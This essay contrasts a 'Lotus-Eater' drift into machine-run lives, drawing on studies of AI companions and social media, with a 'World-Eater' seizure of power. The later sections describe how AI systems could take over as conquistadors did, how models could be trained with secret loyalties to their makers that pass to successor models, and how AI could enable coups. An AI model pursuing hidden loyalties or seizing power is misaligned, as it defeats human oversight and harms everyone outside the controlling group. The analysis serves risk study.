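# Lotus Eaters and World Eaters: Two Paths for Humanity's Merger with Machines

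## What do the names "Lotus Eaters" and "World Eaters" stand for?

The names stand for two ways humanity could merge with its machines. On the Lotus-Eater path, people gradually and willingly adopt comfortable technologies that take over more and more of their lives. On the World-Eater path, powerful agents take control of people and resources, and subjugate or displace those who stand in their way.

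Such agents might be governments, companies, groups of enhanced people, or AI systems acting for themselves. The two names are informal, but the futures they describe have a large literature. Much of it is about transhumanism, which Ross (2019), in *Transhumanism*, describes as a cultural and philosophical movement in favour of radically enhancing human beings by technology. Critics of that movement, AI risk researchers, and several novelists have written about the same futures from other perspectives.

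### The lotus in Homer

The name "Lotus Eaters" comes from Book 9 of the *Odyssey*, Homer's epic about Odysseus's voyage home from the Trojan War. Odysseus lands on an unknown coast and sends three men to find out who lives there. The inhabitants mean them no harm and offer them the lotus, a fruit as sweet as honey. Whoever eats it no longer wants to report back or go home, only to stay with the Lotus-eaters and keep eating. Odysseus drags the weeping men back to the ships, ties them up under the rowing benches and hurries the rest of the crew aboard before they can taste the fruit.

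The modern use of "Lotus Eaters" keeps three features of the story. Nobody forces the fruit on the sailors, eating it does not hurt, and afterwards they do not want to leave. The third feature makes the case hard to judge, because asking the sailors whether they are content would settle little when the fruit has changed the preference they would base their answer on. It is also hard to draw a simple moral from the episode because the only violence in it comes from the rescuer.

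The comparison with Homer is imperfect. His sailors need only one taste, whereas the Lotus-Eater path consists of many small adoptions, any of which a person might still reverse. People who adopt AI systems have also at least heard warnings, while the sailors don't know what the fruit will do to them. Finally, Odysseus can rescue his men because he hasn't eaten the fruit, but if a whole population took this path together, there might be nobody left to rescue them.

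### The terms

"Merger" here means any lasting union of human minds with machines, from constant reliance on AI to life as a computer program. Torres (2026) uses the word in this wide sense in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, which describes AI spreading into every part of life and many people getting used to a push to digitise the world, including themselves. In *The Cyborg Slide Is Coming*, the philosopher Sarah Pessin (2026) expects the change in the next ten years. She thinks people will gain new abilities but lose parts of their humanity that they should work to keep. Under a narrower definition that requires a physical link to the brain, the merger has barely started.

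A brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer, provides such a link. In January 2024 the American company Neuralink implanted one in Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed below the shoulders in a diving accident, and he learned to move a computer cursor by thought.

An upload, or brain emulation, is a working copy of a particular person's mind run on a computer. One imagined example comes from Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, an interview about what might follow human-level AI. Faggella, an AI market researcher, hopes for an upload into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware, where a person could live through a trillion years of bliss while perhaps six hours passed on Earth. He offers the numbers loosely, but taken literally, they would require a mind to run about 1.5 million billion times faster than real time.

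A transhuman is a person partly changed by technology. By a broad definition, Arbaugh already qualifies, as does anyone with a cochlear implant. The blog Astrogator's Logs uses a loose working definition that requires much more: "self-repairing quasi-immortals with extended senses and capabilities".

A posthuman is a successor so changed that the word "human" no longer fits. In *The Gentle Romance*, a short story from Asimov Press, an AI assures a man that his future self, living in virtual worlds and no longer identifying with a body, will be posthuman rather than inhuman, and that he would still recognise it. The man grants that he might, but not in any way that people want today. They disagree about whether a posthuman would continue humanity or replace it, and scholars of transhumanism are similarly divided. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanism can look like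 a break with the idea that humans are exceptional, since it merges them with their own technology. Some analysts instead see it as an inflated humanism that carries the old faith in reason, language and culture into new bodies.

A holdout is a person or community that declines the merger. The closest current example is perhaps the Amish, who do without private cars and mains electricity while their neighbours use both. Holdouts don't try to stop others from merging, unlike the "preservation" camp Faggella describes, whose members would ban both brain-computer interfaces and human-level AI by international law, much as countries have banned human cloning.

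### Four things in each name

Each name combines four things that can vary separately: whether people consent, how fast the change comes, whether the merged agents turn inward or expand, and what happens to holdouts.

Consent comes in degrees. One person studies a technology and wants it, another adopts it because an employer or friends already have, and a third agrees to each small step without ever agreeing to where the steps lead. All three have consented in some sense, and the Lotus-Eater path requires only that nobody compels them. Much of the argument about whether the path is acceptable is about whether that condition is too weak.

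The speed of a change does not show whether people consented to it, even though only gradual change gives them time to object. Comfort could arrive overnight. Literary Hub's *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence* starts from a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth wakes up in a private reality where they can safely experience anything they desire. It then asks how far that is from a life in which meals arrive as soon as people notice they are hungry, and AI agents answer their email and flirt for them on dating apps. Two populations could therefore end up in much the same condition, one after decades of purchases and the other overnight. Conquest can also be gradual, since an agent that bought or seized a little more land and energy each year might take generations to displace everyone else.

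Turning inward means spending life on experience, and expanding means acquiring more of the outside world. An article from Emerj, the research firm that Faggella founded, forecasts that people will turn inward, meeting their needs less through physical reality and more through direct neural interfaces. It predicts that the growing convenience of doing so will draw them into isolated virtual spaces. The article describes the general shift as probably inevitable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from how habits have changed so far.

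But a civilisation can turn inward and expand outward at the same time. In *The Gentle Romance*, people already live in virtual worlds when humanity settles other solar systems. Computers need space and power, so even if everyone paid attention only to their private worlds, machines could still spread from star to star to keep those worlds running. It therefore helps to consider the minds and their infrastructure separately.

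The two names seem to differ most on the fate of holdouts. "Lotus Eaters" implies that people who refuse to merge with machines may stay as they are, while "World Eaters" implies that they may not. But holdouts can lose even if no one attacks them. *Technology will destroy human nature* illustrates this with Spiegelman's monster, a strand of viral genetic material that grew in a test tube, where it no longer had to infect anything. It shed most of its genes and copied itself faster than the intact strands. On this argument, technology loosens the constraints that once made many human traits useful, and whoever drops those traits may eventually outcompete whoever keeps them. That outcome is uncertain because human societies, unlike a test tube, have laws and property rights. An essay in The New Atlantis objects more broadly to the idea that intelligence is bound to pass from humans to machines,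 noting that many developments considered inevitable in the twentieth century never happened.

### Consent and direction crossed

The table below sorts the futures only by consent and direction. Speed and the treatment of holdouts can vary within any of them.

| | Life turns inward | Agents expand outward |
|---|---|---|
| People consent | Lotus-Eater path. Workers and families choose, one product at a time, to spend their days in worlds that an AI generates for them. | Expansion by consent. Volunteers accept enhanced bodies and minds in order to crew a starship. |
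| People do not consent | Forced comfort. An AI with orders to make everyone happy moves the whole population into private realities overnight. | World-Eater path. The Borg, the machine-linked collective in *Star Trek*, absorb every people they meet into their own network. |

Faggella illustrates the Lotus-Eater cell with his own use of screens. He already spends about sixteen hours a day on them, which leaves almost no room for more. Algorithms select a growing share of what he sees, and he expects them soon to generate it too, fitted to a person's past preferences and bodily responses. He would already like his office window in Boston to show a purple sky with a dragon in it. None of this is forced on anyone, and he thinks it needs almost no new technology, except possibly immersive virtual reality.

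The names leave out forced comfort and expansion by consent. Forced comfort combines the pleasures of the lotus with the compulsion of conquest, and a well-meaning overseer could impose it. It is also a less stable category than the table suggests, because consent varies from person to person and a single future can fall into both rows at once. The Literary Hub essay describes a friend who heard about the private realities and asked where to sign up. It suggests that many people would feel the same, given how much hunger, illness and loneliness there is in the present world. That friend would welcome the morning in the thought experiment, while a neighbour who liked the old world would have been taken from it against their will.

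People have been writing about expansion by consent for longer. Astrogator's Logs points out that a good space crew would need robust health, long life, adaptability and the ability to connect directly with the ship, and that transhumanists already pursue these qualities, so the space and transhumanist movements would do better to work together. Centauri Dreams' *Transhumanism and Adaptive Radiation* (2015) has a section on peopling the future called "The Great Voluntaristic Divergence". In biology, adaptive radiation is the branching of one species into many as its descendants settle in different habitats. Koetsier's example is Poul Anderson's novel *The Boat of a Million Years*, in which a handful of people who do not age outlive their era, find they no longer matter in the world around them, and leave by starship.

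In this cell, it is hard to settle whose consent counts. A crew can agree to its own enhancement and departure, but not on behalf of others who wanted the same planets or energy. Voluntary growth can also end harshly, as in Nick Bostrom's evolutionary scenarios, where competition displaces without a conqueror. People can also move from one cell to another. Comfortable people might slowly lose their say over the economy and the state, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Faggella's own hope includes such an ending, in which the bliss in the sugar cube is charity and lasts until a greater intelligence wants the hardware for something productive.

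### Older contrasts of the same shape

In 1985 the American media critic Neil Postman opened *Amusing Ourselves to Death* by contrasting two novels. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) depicts a state that rules through surveillance, censorship and torture. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), entertainment, casual sex and a drug called soma keep people so content that few think of resisting. Postman thought Huxley was the better guide to the United States in the age of television, because a government doesn't need to ban books if nobody wants to read them.

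The novels fit the two paths less well than Postman's contrast does. In Huxley's novel, the state grows citizens in bottles and conditions them in their sleep, so they never chose their pleasures and their comfort is forced. Orwell's Oceania uses force but has no serious plan to expand, and its endless war serves mainly to keep its own population poor and obedient. The novels also differ on holdouts, whom Huxley's rulers send to islands and Orwell's torture until they love the regime. Postman himself worried that people may choose to give up what a tyrant would have to take from them, which is very close to the Lotus-Eater path.

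The journalist Joel Garreau described three scenarios in *Radical Evolution* (2005), a book about technologies that alter human minds and bodies. In the Heaven scenario, which Garreau associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, accelerating progress conquers disease, ageing and poverty. In the Hell scenario, associated with the computer scientist Bill Joy, the same technologies destroy humanity or even all life, through malice or by accident. Both assume that technology largely determines the future. In the Prevail scenario, which draws on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, people have more influence. They muddle through in unpredictable ways, and the strength of the ties between them is a better measure of progress than the power of their machines. Heaven and Hell classify futures by how well they turn out, regardless of consent, so a Lotus-Eater world might look like Heaven to everyone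 living in it. Neither "Lotus Eaters" nor "World Eaters" corresponds to Prevail.

Faggella's grid crosses three destinations with three means of reaching them. The destinations are preservation of humanity as it is, progression with human values still at the centre, and ascension to intelligence beyond the human. The means are strict control, international collaboration and complete openness. Faggella places himself at ascension through collaboration, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at progression through collaboration. Faggella finds that people who favour preservation tend towards control, because little else could stop the spread of AI and brain-computer interfaces, but he sees a danger of authoritarianism in control.

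## How could people drift, one choice at a time, into a life run by machines?

People could drift into a life run by machines in five steps: an assistant that answers questions, a companion to talk to, a delegate that makes decisions, an interface that is never off, and an upload. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, takes one unnamed man through all five in his story *The Gentle Romance* (Asimov Press, January 2025). The story is fiction, not evidence of how real people would behave, but it is useful because Ngo gives the man a reason for every step, and several of those reasons resemble things that researchers have measured in users of chatbots and social media.

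### From assistant to upload

The man wears augmented-reality glasses for several months with their AI assistant switched off, because the thought of an AI watching and judging him makes him shudder. He changes his mind because every app on the glasses has its own AI, and the one that helps him write code cannot see his email. He turns on the built-in assistant so that one system can access everything, and within days he understands why other people like it. He has gained convenience but given up privacy and some practice at finding and remembering things for himself. Turning to the assistant for company then takes no extra effort, since its full record of his life already equips it well for that role.

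He starts talking to it every day about whatever is on his mind, and conversations with people come to feel stressful and cumbersome by comparison. Critics of AI companions often worry about this weakening of human ties. *Heart & Soul*, a collection of expert essays from Imagining the Digital Future, includes two forecasts of how it could happen. The sociologist Aneesh Aneesh argues that companions that respond without any friction may deepen the isolation they soothe. Julia Freeland Fisher, who studies human connection, argues that because AI offers help on demand, people who get their help from it have less reason to ask one another.

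In Ngo's story, the assistant shows the man a summary of his last few conversations with each friend he meets and helps him follow the emotions on people's faces, so he goes out with colleagues and joins a book club. His relationships grow stronger, but his own social skill matters less and less. When he tries to impress an old friend by reciting the assistant's jokes, she outdoes him every time, because she has learned to take in her own assistant's prompts as abstract images instead of words. He learns the technique too, and after a month he rarely needs to read text. Someone already used to saying what a machine suggests has little reason to object when it also suggests what to do.

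The protagonist of Ngo's story starts delegating at work, where information now arrives faster than he can think about it. He finds a service that simulates his reasoning and tells him what he would conclude after thinking for longer. Whenever he solves a problem, he tells the service what summary would have helped him most beforehand, and it learns from these answers to predict his later ones. At first it predicts where he will eat and what he will buy, and later how he will handle a difficult meeting. He resents the voice, then finds that it saves him days of work. Before long this "meta-self" attends meetings in his place, settles questions with other people's meta-selves, and prompts him to ask out Elena, whom he later marries. He gains time and, as Ngo tells it, better judgement, but he gets less of the practice at judging that he would need to notice if the advice went wrong.

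The meta-self is still only an imitation, and the small differences bother him until brain scanners go on sale. He puts one on his desk and another in his living room, then wears a headset that tracks individual neurons, and finally has a "neural lace" implanted that can write to his brain as well as read it. Implants like Noland Arbaugh's do far less. He has the surgery because he has been running copies of parts of his mind in the cloud and worries about whether they fear being shut down, and only the lace would let him keep their memories. Each device fixes a fault in the previous one, so he never has to decide whether he wants the whole series. Afterwards he lives in several virtual worlds at once and no longer separates them from the physical one.

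By the last step, his biological brain is a small, slow part of a mind that runs on hundreds of processors, and he feels more alive when his body is asleep. He and Elena lie down in a hospital and let their bodies die, and he barely feels the transition. Their minds then fuse into one, which later joins a hivemind. The hospital scene can be read as two people moving into machines or as two deaths that left copies behind. The plot can't show which reading is right, because it follows only the minds that continue.

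The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine offers a simulated life in a single decision, whereas Ngo's character accepts his one step at a time. He judges each step against a life that the earlier steps have already changed. When he shuddered at an AI in his glasses, he would surely have refused the lace, but by the time he can buy it, he has spent years with machines reading his thoughts and has come to find their company kind.

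Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described a similar path. According to Torres, Altman has suggested that the merge might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and in 2016 he called uploading our brains to the cloud the extreme version and said he would love it. He has signed up with a company called Nectome to have his own brain uploaded when he dies. Torres asks who would own the computers that run digital minds, and is certain that rich technologists would keep most people out. This is a guess about their motives, but ownership matters even if the guess is wrong, because an upload depends on whoever runs the hardware. A population might also take most of the steps toward uploading but not the last one, because few people could afford it.

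Ngo's story is probably gentler than the real process would be. Nobody in it profits from holding the man's attention, the assistant appears to serve his interests, and his employer never demands that he get the implant. He can spend weeks on a decision that frightens him.

### Products tuned to hold attention

Companies that sell AI companions profit from attention. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the researcher Zhao says these products "are designed to promote engagement". Zhao's colleague Zhang compares them to a "social snack", which relieves loneliness for a while but doesn't meet a person's long-term needs.

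A company could produce the same result without intending to. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated conversations, which reinforces whatever pleases users in the first few minutes, and then release them to people who come back for months. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as simulated emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, and signs of personal investment in the user. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

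To find out what such behaviour does to people, Kirk and colleagues built five versions of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B. They isolated a pattern in the model's internal activity that makes its replies warmer and more personal, then added or subtracted it in measured amounts to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to intensely friendly. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

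In the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and came to like the cold ones more. First impressions therefore overstate how much people will enjoy a friendly model after a month, and a developer who trains on first impressions will make models friendlier than users would later choose.

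The trial also found that participants preferred moderate warmth and that the friendliest version put them off. Commercial pressure would therefore not make models ever more affectionate, at least if people's tastes stay as they are. The typical model released in 2025 was still somewhat less warm than the version people found most appealing, so developers had room to make models warmer before putting people off.

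### Preferences that change with use

The blog post *The Post-Human Future* (2025) discusses an essay by the economist Noah Smith, who writes that "the slide into posthumanity feels pleasant and warm" as he watches TikTok trends or asks ChatGPT about Mongol history. On this account, people keep going because they enjoy it. Findings by Kirk and colleagues complicate that explanation. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and people can want more of something without liking it, as happens in addiction.

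After a month, people who had talked with the warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had talked with the colder ones, by about 6 points out of 100. They also reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. A single conversation had no detectable effect on intentions a month later. People in all groups felt less understood by the AI each week, and the decline was faster with the warmer versions.

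The averages combine several patterns. About 45 per cent of participants came to like their AI more and want it more, which is how people respond to most things they enjoy. Another 23 per cent wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. The rest either lost interest or liked the AI more without growing attached. The researchers estimate that one additional person develops the dependency pattern for every 23 people who talk with a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations are also about emotional matters.

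A six-point difference after twenty-odd conversations is a far weaker effect than Homer's lotus had, though it is in the same direction. Some of the difference may also be the slight sadness people feel when many month-long routines end, since participants' sadness rose mainly in the final week, when they knew they were about to lose access.

A change in how people saw the AI may matter more for the next step, delegating decisions to it. Those who used the warmer versions moved about 14 points toward "friend" on a scale from "tool" to "friend", although participants on average still placed their AI nearer to "tool". They also became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious. People are more used to asking a friend than a tool whom they should marry, so this shift could make delegation seem less strange. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether it does.

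Ngo's character warms to the assistant because it has a complete record of his life. A result from Kirk and colleagues counts against this part of the plot. When they let some models remember earlier conversations, participants found those models neither more engaging nor more likeable. People even felt that warm models without any memory were treating them personally. Friendliness may therefore explain some of the attachment that the story attributes to data. However, a month of short chats is a much less complete record than everything a pair of glasses has recorded.

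### The cost of refusing alone

People may also adopt a technology because everyone around them already has. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measure this pressure in money in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They call a product a trap when its active users would prefer it not to exist. They tested TikTok, Instagram and, for comparison, a maps app in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

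Students first named the payment they would need to give up a platform for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then put a price on having all participating students at their university, themselves included, leave the platform together. The experimenters would later draw a random amount of real money and offer it only to students whose earlier answers implied they would accept it, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

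Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to quit alone, and Instagram users wanted $47. To have everyone quit together, TikTok users would have paid an average of $24, and Instagram users $6. These answers are consistent because a student who quits alone still lives on a campus where everybody else uses the platform, whereas quitting together removes it from campus life. The table puts the averages on one scale by setting the value of a campus without the platform to zero.

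| Situation of the average user over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| No participating student uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, this student included | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everybody else uses it and this student has quit | −$79 | −$53 |

Suppose TikTok reaches a campus that did not have it. As others join, a student who stays off it goes from zero towards −$79, because more of what people talk about happens there. Joining at that point raises the student to −$24. The $55 gain is large enough to explain why the student signs up without compulsion, but the student is still $24 worse off than before TikTok arrived. Every choice was voluntary and sensible, yet the average user would pay to undo the result. No individual could choose whether everyone else joined. The usual economic measure of consumer benefit takes everyone else's use as given, so it includes the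 $55 gain but leaves out the loss that came before it.

The theory also explains how a trap can begin with enthusiasts. The first people to join a small platform mostly do so because they like it, since they would miss little by staying away. Later recruits are more likely to join because they fear being left out. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished a platform did not exist why they stayed, 40 per cent of those on TikTok and 76 per cent of those on Instagram gave this fear as their main reason. Platforms can also leave non-users worse off. Among students who did not use TikTok, 83 per cent would have paid something to remove it from campus for four weeks, as would 56 per cent of those who did not use Instagram.

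About 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform when money was involved, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 per cent, so neither platform had a majority of its users against it on both measures. The results are also limited to college students, who may feel social pressure more than most adults do. But the method does not make every product look unwanted, since only 5 per cent of respondents wished the maps app did not exist.

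How well the result applies to AI depends on the step. A companion works as well for its owner if nobody else has one, and a person without a companion loses little when a neighbour gets one, unless the neighbour stops calling. People without assistants or delegates can lose more when others have them. In the Asimov Press story, the man learns to read images because he can no longer keep up with his friend's wit. Once meta-selves settle matters among themselves, anyone without one must attend every meeting in person or miss the decision. Such pressure could make an optional product necessary for taking part. Bursztyn and colleagues did not test any AI products, so the size of the effect for AI is unknown.

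### What companions have done to their users so far

A third of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, according to a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and only about one in twenty used a product designed for companionship. Use was concentrated among the young and people who already used AI heavily. The survey appeared in December 2025, and the shares have probably grown since. Kirk and colleagues also cite a report that put use of AI companions among American teenagers as high as 70 per cent, but such totals can include people who tried one briefly. Social media still takes up far more of people's time. Bursztyn and colleagues cite 5.24 billion active users in late 2025 and say the typical user spends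 more than two hours a day on it.

The largest early trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports that none of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four measures.

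Headlines saying that chatbots cause loneliness usually rest on findings like that last one, which does not establish cause. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so loneliness may have led people to chat more. The trial also had no group without AI. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, note that the slight drops in loneliness and socialising over time in the trial's first version may reflect trends in the wider population. They add that the associations with heavy use were small, though detectable in so large a sample.

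Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. Four weeks later, 22 per cent of those who answered in the Replika group had kept using the app after the study, compared with 62 per cent in the other group who had kept playing word games. This counts against the idea that companion apps are unusually habit-forming, although people whom researchers pay to try one may be less susceptible than those who seek one out.

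Other trials suggest that the main loss is what people could have done with the time they spend talking to a chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a month with a warm model neither improved nor harmed emotional and social health compared with a cold one. Participants who discussed their feelings with the AI ended up with marginally worse emotional health than those who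 discussed politics with it.

Studies have also found benefits, mostly over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people felt less lonely after a session with a chatbot than before it, and had underestimated how much it would help. Kirk and colleagues saw a similar lift in mood after conversations with the warmer models, but it faded over the weeks. These results are compatible because a chatbot may give a lonely person real relief on a bad evening without changing the loneliness itself, and that relief gives the person a reason to come back.

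Longer studies do not randomly assign participants. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. A survey of 404 regular companion users by Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found no direct link between usage and loneliness, which was instead associated with neuroticism, social network size and problematic use.

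Some committed users of AI companions eventually stop using them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Roughly a quarter of those 439 (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether. Over the same period, people who kept using chatbots for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they saw less of other people. More than 60 per cent of the original users never answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully make up for losing so many users, so the true share who quit could be well above or below a quarter.

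### From ten minutes a day to a whole life

Most participants in these trials used a chatbot for five to ten minutes a day, and none did so for more than four weeks. Absorption would take up most of a person's waking hours for decades, so the small effects found in the trials neither predict large effects from absorption nor rule them out. A month might be too short to detect a slow loss of friendships or the boredom that eventually sends people elsewhere. People found the warm models steadily less engaging over time, which suggests that boredom is a real possibility for products like today's.

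The trials also cover little of the sequence, only companions and, to some extent, assistants. None of them had participants hand over decisions, wear a constant interface or connect their brains to anything, so they don't test the last three steps of Ngo's story. The claim that one step makes the next look smaller has only indirect support, from the shifts in intentions and beliefs that Kirk and colleagues measured within the companion step.

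A long sequence also gives people many chances to stop. If three-quarters of users carried on at each of the five steps, about the share of returning Character.AI users who still used chatbots after a year, fewer than a quarter would complete the path. This is only an illustration, because people who drop one product may take up another. The share who carry on at later steps could also be much higher, because of pressure from other people's adoption, or lower, because surgery is a harder choice than an app. Nearly everyone would be absorbed only if almost no one stopped at any step, which is far from the pattern with AI companions so far.

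The evidence from social media more strongly supports a narrower claim, that many people can choose to adopt a product without being glad of it, and that its spread can leave those who refuse it worse off. A society could therefore take several steps along the Lotus-Eater path without most of its members wanting to, even if the products were only mildly habit-forming. Whether it would take the later steps depends largely on how much people lose by deciding for themselves once their colleagues and friends have stopped. A trial could begin to measure this loss by giving people a delegate for a year and then taking it away.

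## How could a few powerful agents subjugate or displace everyone else?

A few powerful agents could subjugate or displace everyone else in four stages. One of them gains an advantage, turns it into power that does not depend on other people's cooperation, makes its position permanent, and decides what happens to everyone else.

The agent might be a state, a company, a small group whose AI systems obey only them, a clan of copied uploads, or AI systems acting for themselves. A state already has an army and police, but its courts and officials may object. A company might build the most capable AI before any government does, but it has no soldiers. A small group inside a state or company might only need to control whose orders the AI follows. AI systems have no property or legal standing, but they already run on the computers of institutions that have both. Nobody has made an upload yet, so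 a clan of copies is the most speculative candidate.

### Gaining an advantage

A lead of a few months matters more the faster a technology improves. Suppose two rivals improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If their AI doubles in capability every year, the leader's is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. Progress that fast would probably require recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones in turn. Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that many circles in San Francisco discuss recursive self-improvement as perhaps only a few months away.

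Rivals are the main obstacle at this stage. Mitchell Porter, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, observes that no nation has yet had an overwhelming lead, because a rival is always close behind or several powers are evenly matched. Porter accepts that AI might change this. The closest exception so far is probably the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first and a public tired of war, so the monopoly gave it no direct control over its rival.

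But an advantage may not need to be overwhelming. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues this in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), using three early sixteenth-century conquests.

| Commander | Force | Opponents | What else helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 men on landing | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Local allies, and smallpox from 1520 |
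| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 soldiers on arrival | The Inca empire, which was larger still | A civil war, an epidemic and Inca allies |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Rich trading ports, some with more cannons than he had | Local allies, better ships and support from Portugal |

Kokotajlo attributes the victories to somewhat better technology combined with more experience of this kind of war and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and good training could have taken Mexico. By analogy, an AI system might need only the sort of advantage Cortés had to take over, and would not need miraculous weapons or irresistible powers of persuasion.

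In the comments on the essay, Matthew Barnett objects that disease was the main reason the Spanish were able to conquer the Aztecs and Incas. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did and killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir around 1526, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Barnett also points to Africa, where Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth century, although many societies there had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases that killed so many Native Americans.

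Kokotajlo answers that a society that outnumbers its invaders ten thousand to one would still outnumber them a thousand to one after losing nine-tenths of its people. Barnett thinks such a loss destroys far more than nine-tenths of a society's power, because the chain of command collapses. The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo, since Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found allies in the city of Tlaxcala before smallpox struck, but Peru supports Barnett. Afonso had no help from disease, but he seized ports without toppling the empires inland.

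Kokotajlo once added a caveat that such conquests may require a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three history books. He said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed. The caveat seems right for Peru, at least. He also writes that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes, which is too generous. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence from Spain for more than two centuries.

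Local allies are a bigger problem for the analogy. At the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts infantilise the native population and present the conquest as a just war, so they probably understate what the allies did. The "small force" led a large coalition, whose other members could have ended the campaign by going home. Kokotajlo accepts that diplomacy was central and imagines a similar AI takeover, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up in charge.

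*Precedents for the unprecedented*, a more recent essay, acknowledges the Inca civil war and argues that a superintelligent AI would have a far larger advantage in foresight than Pizarro had. Even so, an AI that won as Pizarro did would depend on human allies until late in its conquest, and they would have time to reconsider.

### Ruling without soldiers, officials or workers

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz seized Berlin with a brigade in March 1920. Civil servants refused to obey them, workers across Germany went on strike, and the new government collapsed in less than a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev but failed to keep power, partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

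Much of the protection ordinary people have against their rulers comes from being needed. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak a plan or fail to carry it out, and workers can stop producing the goods and paying the taxes that fund the regime. They rarely have to do so, because a ruler who expects refusal will avoid giving the order or will offer something in return.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research institute Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this protection. Once machines can fight, administer and produce as well as people, a leader no longer has to persuade people to do this work. They think a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways AI raises the danger.

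The first is open loyalty, where a head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Human soldiers swear an oath to a constitution and have families among the people they might be ordered to attack, but a machine has neither unless its designers give it some equivalent, such as a rule against helping anyone seize power unlawfully.

The makers of an AI system could also train it to serve its customers normally while staying secretly loyal to them, like a spy working in a foreign ministry. This is the most plausible route to power for a company, which has no army of its own but might supply AI systems to one. If AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without any human taking part.

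The third danger is exclusive access. If only a few insiders could use the most capable AI, they would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists and engineers, while everyone trying to hold them to account would have only weaker systems. The insiders might first use the AI to gain influence legally, then try to seize power later if that influence wasn't enough.

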